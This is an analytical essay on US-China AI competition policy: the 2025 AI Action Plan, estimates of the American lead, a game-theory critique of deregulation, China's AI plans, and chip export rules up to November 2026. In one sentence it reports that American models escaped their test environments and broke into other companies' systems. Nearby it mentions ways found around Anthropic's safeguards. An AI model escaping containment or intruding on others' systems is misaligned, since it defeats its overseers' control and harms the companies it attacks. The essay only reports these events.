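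Whether AI is a race affects which policies look sensible. In a race, anything that slows American companies helps China, but if there is no race, it is harder to justify giving up safeguards to gain a few months.

### What the United States was supposed to win

The three officials wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and will gain economically and militarily too. An ecosystem here means the chips, data centres, models and applications a country's companies supply, and everyone who builds on them. The officials also wanted America to have the most powerful models, but their main goal was for the world to use American technology widely. They thought slow adoption by large organisations was a bigger obstacle than any shortage of good models.

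The AI Action Plan rarely names China, referring mostly to "adversaries" and "rivals". Where it does mention China, it warns that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and it accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also calls for the government to test Chinese models.

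The AI Action Plan does not estimate the capability gap. It says that America leads in models, chips and data centres, and that the dangers of its best models are probably a preview of what adversaries will have "in the near future", which implies that the lead is short. The plan treats China as a rival to plan against. Its diplomatic proposals aim to win over allies and counter Chinese influence, and none involves negotiating with Beijing.

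Five groups of measures rest on the race:

| Area | What the officials recommended | How the race supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Repeal federal rules that hinder AI; limit AI funding for states with restrictive AI laws | Rules cost American companies time |
| Data centres and energy | Exempt some projects from environmental review; open federal land; keep existing power plants running and add nuclear and geothermal | China adds power faster |
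| Exports | Sell complete packages of American chips, models, software and standards to friendly countries | Countries that can't buy American will buy from rivals |
| Chip enforcement | Check where advanced chips end up; control the parts of chip-making machines, not just whole machines | Compute has military uses |
| Tests of Chinese models | Have CAISI look for censorship, party talking points and hidden security flaws, and compare capabilities | Officials need to know what rivals can do |

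Some of the plan's measures would make sense without a race. The United States might want a better grid anyway, and hidden flaws in a foreign model matter whichever country is ahead. The case for lighter regulation depends far more on the race, because much of it rests on the claim that a competitor gains from every delay.

Alongside deregulation, the AI Action Plan recommended research into why models behave as they do and tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

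### Sacks's estimate of three to six months

Six weeks before the launch, Sacks told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that China was "maybe" three to six months behind the United States in AI, not "years and years behind us." He called it "a very close race" and warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, Reuters). The White House then clarified that he meant only models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

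Sacks gave a fuller account in an interview that summer, reported in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. He again put the US lead in models at three to six months. He thought Nvidia was about two years ahead of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and that TSMC was several years ahead of SMIC in manufacturing. TSMC is Taiwanese, but Sacks counted it on "the Western side of the ledger".

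He did not explain his estimate of three to six months, which is shorter than Amodei's January estimate of seven to ten. Fox Business supported the idea of a close race with figures from Stanford's AI Index, which showed the American lead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. But Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned in the same report that AI developers are very good at preparing models for particular tests. The gap may therefore be larger in ordinary use than on MMLU.

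By June 2026 Sacks had left his White House post and thought the lead was "six to nine months", according to Market Briefs. He still advised light regulation, saying that "every month counts" and that a regulator for AI like the one for medicines could make America lose the race. Trump had said in January 2026 that America was leading China "by a lot", while experts told PolitiFact that it was ahead by months. The administration preferred light regulation throughout, so that preference can't have depended much on any one of these estimates.

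### The case for treating AI as a race

The argument begins with military power. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can use AI to sift intercepted data, plan operations and find flaws in an enemy's software. A lead of even a few months could matter in cyber conflict, because the side that first has a model able to find such flaws can fix its own systems before the other side can attack them. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that in military AI "speed wins". According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, he also said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend.

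In an older argument, the political scientist A.F.K. Organski claimed that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side wouldn't dare to. On this view, American dominance in AI would make war less likely. But it isn't clear that a three-to-six-month lead in models is a large enough imbalance.

The contest over standards is a second reason to hurry. Once a company has built its products around particular chips and software, switching is expensive, so the country that wins customers early may keep them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Fox Business that America had to "control the standard" by getting every developer and country to build on its technology. In May 2026 the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argued that to control the standard, the United States had to compete on price and quantity as well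 as performance.

Huang's company would profit from such a policy, but he has a point about switching costs, at least for chips. The argument is weaker for open-weight models. A company can run Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia chips today and replace it with another model fairly easily, so the models in an ecosystem can be Chinese while the chips stay American.

The most serious worry is that a country could fall behind and never catch up. If AI does much of the work of AI research, a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner, and a small lead could grow until it is decisive. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a widespread belief in Washington that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work, gains a permanent strategic advantage. Graylin disputes key parts of this account but accepts that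 the competition is real. If the belief is right, a lead of a few months could matter more than anything else in AI policy, and even a small chance of losing it would justify large risks. In 2025, however, the belief was mostly a forecast about how fast AI could improve AI.

Distrust of Beijing strengthens all of these arguments. Lawfare quotes Vance as fearing that Americans who paused for safety might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The Washington Examiner opinion article *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* accepts that the worst risks call for cooperation but argues that China is not a responsible enough partner, so American leadership has to come first.

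### Abiri's objection to deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, published the most direct reply a month after the plan. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, does not argue about whether "race" is a good metaphor. He asks whether dropping safety rules to go faster makes a country more secure. He summarises the policy as "win first, tidy up later" and argues that it pays only if three things are true:

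1. A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase.
2. Safety rules slow companies down enough to affect the outcome.
3. Getting there first brings more security than hasty, lightly supervised deployment takes away.

Abiri thinks all three are false. His best evidence is against a lasting lead. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet the gap in benchmark scores shrank. He cites the same MMLU figures as Fox Business, and a similar narrowing on MATH, a mathematics test, where the gap fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. He also notes that the American lead on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3% to 1.7% in about a year, but these percentages mean little because the site's ratings have an arbitrary zero point.

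These figures show that Chinese companies quickly matched particular American models. But American companies keep releasing better ones, and CAISI still found a lag of about eight months in 2026. A country can stay eight months ahead for years even if its rival copies every advance eight months later, so the question is how much an eight-month lead matters.

Abiri is less convincing on whether safety rules slow companies down. Much of his evidence comes from other industries, and a survey of investors that he presents as evidence about AI regulation was about digital assets. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and the median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that well-designed rules can be faster than badly designed ones, but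 a 9.9-month review would still last longer than Sacks's three-to-six-month lead.

Abiri points out that Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited about six months for the security assessment that China requires of public chatbots. The wait counts against Sacks's claim after R1 that China imposed no comparable rules, but it is also evidence that rules can delay a product by as much as the entire American lead. The assessment delayed only ERNIE's release, though, and Baidu could keep developing the model in the meantime. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

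He expects deregulation to do more harm to security over time. In the near term it makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier, then it helps small groups build biological weapons, and eventually it could produce AGI that nobody can control or recall. Many of these harms would cross borders. A rival doesn't need to build a dangerous model if it can steal or download one, so a country that wins the race without securing its models may lose the benefit almost at once. This is a strong argument for protecting model weights and testing models before release, but a weaker one against deregulation in general, since many AI rules have nothing to do with weapons or loss of control.

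### The choice as a payoff table

A simple game shows how much depends on Abiri's three assumptions. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to keep safeguards or race by dropping them to go faster. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

If both keep safeguards, each scores 0. A country that races alone gains 6 from its lead, and the other loses 6. Each country that races also causes accidents and misuse that cost both countries 2. If both race, neither gains on the other. The American score comes first in each cell:

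| | China keeps safeguards | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps safeguards** | 0, 0 | −8, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, −8 | −4, −4 |

The United States does better by racing whether China keeps its safeguards (4 against 0) or races too (−4 against −8). Chinese officials can reason the same way, so both countries race and score −4 each, when both would have scored 0 by keeping their safeguards. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits Abiri's title well because each country's sensible choice leaves both less safe.

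But it does not fit his conclusion that the only way to win is not to play. In this table, the country that refuses to play while the other races does worst of all. The way out is an agreement that each side can check the other is keeping. Abiri's advice to keep safeguards regardless follows only if the numbers are different:

| Assumption | Gain from leading alone | Loss from falling behind | Harm to each country per racer | Best choice |
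|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead lasts, safeguards are slow and the added danger is modest | 6 | 6 | 2 | Race, whatever the other does |
| Rivals soon catch up, or safeguards cost little time | 1 | 1 | 2 | Keep safeguards, whatever the other does |
| Dropping safeguards is very dangerous | 6 | 6 | 8 | Keep safeguards, whatever the other does |
| Falling behind hurts far more than leading helps | 1 | 6 | 2 | Do what the other does |

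In the table, a country does better by racing when the effect on its position outweighs the harm its own racing does to it. The other side's racing harms the country whether or not it races too, so that harm doesn't affect the choice.

If falling behind hurts a country far more than leading helps it, each country would keep its safeguards as long as it trusted the other to keep its own, and would race otherwise. American officials who wrongly thought China was racing would then drop their safeguards, and China would have reason to do the same. Under these assumptions, calling AI a race could help start one, so it matters whether China's stated aims amount to racing.

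People who say "China will do it anyway" often assume that one reckless country is enough to cause most of the harm. If so, joining in would add little danger, and racing against a country that is already racing would look better than it does here, but there would still be no reason to go first.

Sacks's estimate of a three-to-six-month lead fits poorly with his policy. With a smaller lead, America could more easily lose first place through a delay, but China would also match its capabilities sooner. His argument works only if a few months are very valuable in themselves, as they might be in cyber conflict, or if the lead grows on its own because AI speeds up AI research. Otherwise, a close race is a reason to doubt that dropping safeguards would gain America much.

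The game leaves out much of how AI decisions are made. It has governments choose once, but they choose many times, and private companies make most of the decisions. The game also applies only to safeguards. The United States can build power plants or test Chinese models without giving up any safeguards, so Abiri's objection doesn't apply to most of the plan.

### Whether a race needs a finish line

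Other critics object to the word "race". Two days before the plan came out, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that studies defence, argued in a commentary that AI has no clear endpoint, unlike building a nuclear weapon or landing on the Moon. The country that gains most may not be the one that builds the most advanced models first. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, objected to treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor".

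Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio had compared AI to the space race, which had a clear finish once Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. But Axios pointed out that victories in earlier races of this kind had not lasted long or meant much. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly noted that the United States could not keep nuclear weapons to itself. He expected Chinese labs to follow closely even if American labs built superintelligence, unless the first lab to build it immediately gained a decisive advantage.

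Sacks did define winning the race. He told Fox Business that America would have won if about 80% of the world used American technology in five years, and lost if Huawei had 80%. This can at least be measured, but it leaves out most of the likely results, such as an American share of 60%. A country could also pass the test while its rival had the better military AI.

How officials define winning also changes what they should do about chips. Someone who wants American technology to reach 80% of the world has a reason to sell Nvidia chips widely, perhaps even in China, while someone who wants the largest lead in capability has a reason to withhold them. In October 2025, Sacks defended the administration against people who wanted a harder line on Beijing by saying that he was a "China hawk" too and wanted America to win, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism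 of China Stance* (2025). Both sides accepted that there was a race but still disagreed about how hard a line to take.

Another defence of the word is that countries can compete without a finish line, as companies do. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre keep the word but count at least five races, including races to develop AI, to use it in the economy and in national security, and to shape the technology other countries rely on, as well as a race to the bottom. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Mathew Burrows of the Stimson Center and the researcher Broderick McDonald also accept that the countries are competing, but argue that using AI at scale matters far more than having the best model.

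This defence justifies the word "race" but weakens the case for deregulation. Putting off safeguards until the race is won only makes sense if the race ends. In a competition that never ends, there is always another month to gain by leaving safeguards off, so they are never restored. Rules that companies can live with for decades make more sense in that kind of contest than a sprint without rules.

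Some critics also ask who benefits from talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Abiri documents that when the White House asked for comments on its own plan in early 2025, OpenAI's submission warned of a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake America by 2030 and also complained about state AI laws. Google called for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. The companies' warnings may still be true, but their interest in the policy is a reason to want independent evidence.

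### What the administration has done since

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, checked the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record on 27 August 2026. In *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), it counted 7 as complete, 54 as partly implemented and 9 as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. Agencies had done best on recommendations they could meet by publishing something, and worse on those that required building things or reaching agreements with companies and other governments.

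| Area | Done by late August 2026 | Not yet done |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | December 2025 order to identify state AI laws to challenge; a Justice Department task force to fight them in court | A national law overriding state rules, which the White House asked Congress for in March 2026 |
| Data centres and energy | First projects admitted to a federal scheme meant to speed up permitting; federal sites selected; about $1.9 billion offered for transmission upgrades | No completed data centres, new power or measurable cut in permitting times that the Wilson Center could attribute to the plan |
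| Exports | Export programme set up, with 78 applications | No priority packages named, and no public financing for one |
| Chip enforcement | Biden-era controls on chips and chip-making equipment largely kept | No major revision of those controls |
| Tests of Chinese models | CAISI evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and a joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities | No public sign of how agencies use the results |

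The administration also started programmes to spread AI within government. The Pentagon's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, launched in December 2025 and had more than 1.5 million active users by June 2026, according to GovCIO's *One Year Later*. This fits the plan's emphasis on adoption, though the number of users doesn't show whether the military has become more effective.

Progress was slow in the areas where the officials most wanted to catch up with China or stop it from winning customers. They had named China's grid as a particular worry, and a year later the government had offered funding and selected sites, but these had produced no new electricity. The Wilson Center blamed how hard it has become to build infrastructure in America, not the administration. Along with regulation, delays in getting power to data centres were slowing American AI, and removing AI rules does not shorten those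 delays.

Events in 2026 also pushed the White House away from its own strategy. In June it used a temporary export control to limit foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. Sacks objected that restricting the best American models could undercut the strategy Trump had announced a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's approach to security had departed from the plan and unsettled the market.

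The race argument could be used for or against restricting a model, since a restriction slows American companies and their exports but also keeps a capability out of rivals' hands. By August, officials were considering a ban on Chinese models and warning that Chinese labs were quickly closing the gap, according to Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands*.

Trump still favoured light regulation that September, even after American models had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Officials were wary of weakening the US lead over China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations,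 and a board committee to follow up on problems. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*.

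## China's AI Plus plan and what Chinese labs say they are aiming for

Whether the United States should race to build AGI depends partly on whether China is racing too. The Chinese government's published plans focus mostly on getting AI into factories, schools, phones and public offices, rather than on the contest to build AGI first that many people in Washington picture. But the people who run China's leading labs often talk about AGI much as their American rivals do.

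### What the AI Plus plan asks for

The main government document is the guidance on "AI Plus" that the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released on 26 August, a month after the White House's AI Action Plan. It instructs every ministry and provincial government to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's well-being, government and international cooperation. The targets cover smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user:

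| By | Uptake of smart devices and agents | Wider aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70% | AI deeply integrated into the six fields |
| 2030 | Over 90% | AI a major source of economic growth |
| 2035 | No figure | A fully "intelligent" economy and society |

The State Council did not say whether these are percentages of people, companies or devices. It counts AI-equipped phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables as smart devices, so phone replacements alone could take China a long way towards 90%. None of the targets concerns how capable Chinese models should be or when they should match American ones.

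The State Council's guidance does not mention AGI or superhuman AI. The risks it lists are those of existing models, such as false answers and biased algorithms. The State Council still backed research, calling for new model designs, more efficient training, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It wanted to encourage researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories", and it wanted universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

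The absence of an AGI goal from the guidance is only weak evidence that China has none, because a government with a secret AGI programme would be unlikely to announce it in a circular to the provinces. The guidance is better evidence of what officials across China have orders to work on. Most of it is administrative instruction that few foreigners would read, although the passages on AI as an "international public good" were probably written with other governments in mind.

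### What the 2026 five-year plan added

In March 2026 China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030. Much of its AI material repeats AI Plus, sometimes almost word for word, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The main addition is a call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The newsletter noted that AGI had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention in 2023.

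The term translated as "AGI" in China's five-year plan, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, may not mean AGI in the American sense. It can also mean "general-purpose AI". A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* preferred that translation and said Chinese AI plans had used the phrase since 2017. In that case, the planners were asking for versatile models, which already exist. Even if they meant AGI, "exploring pathways" does not commit anyone to a date or a result.

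The planners wrote much more firmly about chips. In Euclera's English translation of the *15th Five-Year Plan*, they promise "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies. Foreign governments can withhold most of these, so the part of the plan on self-sufficiency comes closest to a crash programme. General intelligence comes up once more, under brain science, where the planners want to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". This is one line in a long list of research projects that also includes fusion reactors and a mission to the edge of the solar system.

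Beijing still aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa noted that the Five-Year Plan has much in common with Trump's AI Action Plan. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, and the Chinese planners wrote of "fierce international competition". He counted 52 mentions of AI in the Chinese plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

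Before the plan came out, Arcesati predicted in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the planners would bet heavily on AI, and warned that this would not guarantee success. After its release, Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Both can be right, because the planners expect a great deal from using AI but promise very little about AGI.

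### The case that China is running other races

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026), Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. He says this is because they can't match American companies on computing power and because the government steers them towards practical uses. In his testimony to Congress a month later, published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), he said more bluntly that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI".

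Chinese labs have put unusual effort into getting more from each chip. Besides using mixture-of-experts designs, some have used lower-precision numbers than DeepSeek did in V3. Weights stored in 4 bits, for example, take up a quarter of the memory they would in 16. Moonshot built the 4-bit format into the training of one of its models, so the model runs that way from the start.

This describes how Chinese labs work, but it is poor evidence that they want something different. A lab that halves the cost of training can spend the savings on a better model, as Amodei expected American companies to do. Efficiency may also be the only way for a company short of chips to stay near the frontier.

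**Adoption.** Most leading Chinese labs give away their models' weights and hope to charge for related services. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, emphasises this more than Chan does. He argues that China, unlike the United States, recognises that the country with the most powerful model may not be the dominant AI power.

The US and Chinese governments are both competing for adoption, so that contrast is too sharp. The White House's AI Action Plan puts worldwide use of American technology first, and Sacks defined winning as an 80% share of the world market. Openness is not a fixed national strategy for China either, since Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private.

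The thesis is strongest for physical products. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a priority for a new $138 billion state venture fund. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who contributed to the DigiChina collection, counted robotaxis in more than 20 Chinese cities and commercial robotaxi services in six American ones. Chan accepts that Google's Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving technology, but he expects American robot makers to have more trouble producing at scale.

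Chan does not try to separate the effect of chip scarcity from that of policy, and the difference matters for predicting what Chinese companies will do. If they focus on cheap models and applications because they lack chips, they may turn to larger models as soon as they get more. Extra chips would change less if companies have this focus because they think applications are more profitable or because officials want it.

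### The labs that do want AGI

Chan named two exceptions to his account, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Liang was already aiming for AGI in May 2023, when few people outside China were paying attention to him. He told a Chinese outlet that month that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next, and gave this as a reason for founding DeepSeek, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023).

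Liang went into far more detail in a four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates part of it. His plan starts with continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after training ends. He admitted that nobody had found a method that worked, but he expects general intelligence to follow easily once someone does.

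In the meantime, he wants each DeepSeek model to be useful above all to DeepSeek itself, by speeding up work on the next one. He called this the fastest route to AGI. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but he thinks progress could become non-linear as AI accelerates AI research, and he sees no limit yet to making language models larger. His plan is close to what people in Washington fear most, which is that a rival will use its AI to build better AI.

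Liang's priorities also differ from the government's. Officials want robots and consumer applications now, but Liang would leave robots until AI can improve itself. He had also considered closing DeepSeek's consumer products, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but it is probably genuine. *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report that an institution involved in the investment had verified it. According to ChinaTalk, Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, so he is unlikely to have meant the remarks for foreigners.

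DeepSeek's founder had an incentive to talk about AGI because he was raising money, but he put up 40% of the 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) round himself and had been saying much the same about AGI for three years. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he also told the investors DeepSeek would build its own large computing clusters.

The evidence about Moonshot's Yang Zhilin is thinner. He spoke in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference that Tsinghua University and Z.ai hosted. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he quoted a conversation with his own company's chatbot to argue that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. Moonshot's release of the very large Kimi K3 six months later is better evidence that he means to compete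 at the frontier.

Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told the same conference that AGI was worth a long-term investment and that his company would keep scaling its models while looking for new methods. Tang, Liang, Wu and Yang lead four of China's five main AI developers. Chan's account fits the government and most of the industry, but his "exceptions" run most of the labs that could plausibly reach the frontier.

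### What the state is paying for

A founder's ambitions would matter more if the Chinese government were funding them, but most of the public money that reporters and officials have described is for shared infrastructure. Liang told his investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, since he was probably trying to reassure them that he would be careful with money. State-owned companies have also bought shares in DeepSeek.

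Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June 2026 that officials were drafting a five-year programme of connected data centres. Government borrowing would pay for most of it, state companies would run most of the centres, and at least 80% of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers. The $295 billion works out to about $59 billion a year, or 8% of the $725 billion that leading American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026. The programme was still under discussion, and the total did not include spending by private companies such as Alibaba.

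A month later the state planning agency forecast a larger sum, 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks by 2030, mostly from companies (Xinhua, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*, 2026). That is still only about $118 billion a year. Data centres cost less to build in China, which narrows the difference somewhat but does not come close to eliminating it.

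Officials describe the national computing network as a public service. At a Shanghai conference in July, they compared using it to flipping a light switch, according to Zhang (2026), in *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explained in the DigiChina collection that the network is supposed to send work to underused data centres. Local governments had built many of these to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them.

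Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, nearly triple the total a year earlier. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Chips scattered across dozens of half-empty centres add to this total, but they don't make it possible to train a frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips working closely together. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that Americans often mistake China's resources for useful capabilities and its ambitions for achievements.

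The "ultra-large" clusters are different because a lab could train a frontier model on one. If the government built several and gave them to one or two labs, that would be much stronger evidence of a state push for AGI than the wording of any plan. So far the five-year plan only proposes to explore building them.

### How Chinese researchers rate their chances

At AGI-Next the moderator asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called it a dangerous question. Pressed for a number, he said 20%, and that this was "already very optimistic". *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, by Liu for CNN, instead quotes him as saying "below 20 percent".

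Lin's reason was computing power. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much as China, and that American labs spent much of theirs on research into next-generation models. Alibaba used most of its computing power to serve existing customers. This supports the view that Chinese labs focus on practical work more because they lack computing power than because they prefer that work.

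Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability was "quite high". He said China quickly reproduces whatever others discover and often improves on it. But he said the outcome depended on China making its own advanced chip-making machines, finding business customers willing to pay and, most importantly, producing more researchers who take risks on unproven ideas. Tang, in his own talk, warned that the gap with America "might still be widening", because the success of Chinese open models made people forget how much American companies kept closed.

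These researchers' pessimism deserves some weight because they know their own labs well and it is awkward for them to admit in public that they are behind. But the pessimism was also useful to them. Tang suggested that the government could help give researchers more time for real innovation, and the moderator closed the panel by appealing for more money and computing power for China's AGI industry. Foreign officials deciding on export controls could also read the transcript. If Lin is right, the US has a one-in-five chance of losing its lead within five years, which is large enough for American planners to take seriously.

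Liang and Yao disagree about what holds China back. Liang told his investors in May that the main gap with the United States was resources, not know-how. If he is right, more chips would help Chinese labs a great deal. Yao emphasizes risk-taking, which implies that chips alone would help the labs copy American advances faster but not take the lead.

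## Selling advanced chips to China, from the H20 to the remote-access rule of November 2026

If Liang is right that Chinese labs mainly lack resources, American decisions about chips affect them more than anything else Washington does. Those decisions have changed direction several times since April 2025. The people arguing over them mostly agree that Chinese models are close to American ones and that Chinese chips are well behind, but disagree about whether that is a reason to sell China American chips.

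### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 controls ended sales of the H800. The H20 has about a seventh of the computing performance of the H100, then the standard chip for training frontier models, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, and the company took a multibillion-dollar charge on its inventory. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites the charge as a sign of how much the rules had disrupted the market. In July the administration reversed course and promised the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue.

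In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how many some countries could buy. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the bureau also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export rules. It added that supplying chips to data centres that trained models for Chinese companies was a warning sign of possible military use.

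Trump went further in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The government was to receive 25% of the revenue. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, or roughly seven times as fast as the H20, and has more memory than the H100. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Shortly before, after Huang met Trump, Congress had dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips.

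On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the department's licensing records public. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and officials had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). All were H200s or a comparable chip from AMD. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. ByteDance's approvals came to about 150,000, based on the figures in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

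Few of these chips reached China. None had shipped by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped them. The company said the approvals came with strict conditions. Beijing also had reasons to discourage the purchases, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. With so few shipments, the H200 decision provides very little evidence of how large sales would affect the American lead or Huawei.

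### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies had also found that they could use advanced American chips by renting them abroad. The October 2023 rules banned exporting the chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting out their computing power. Demand then grew in countries near China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A Chinese lab could send its data to one of these countries, train a model there and download the weights.

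On 19 November 2026 a rule against this took effect. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one.
- A data centre that already has the chips needs permission before it starts renting that much power to a Chinese company. Those already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.
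- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the final user is an American company that meets reporting requirements.
- Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

The rule also covers non-Chinese companies that rent computing power to train models for Chinese companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Without this provision, a Chinese lab could have avoided the license requirement by hiring an intermediary to do the training.

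The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which officials calculate by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. That equals about 750 H100s, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. With 750 chips, the 2.8 million chip-hours of training would take about five months instead of two. Without a licence, a Chinese lab can therefore still rent enough computing power to train a model like the two-year-old V3, but training a current frontier model would take far longer.

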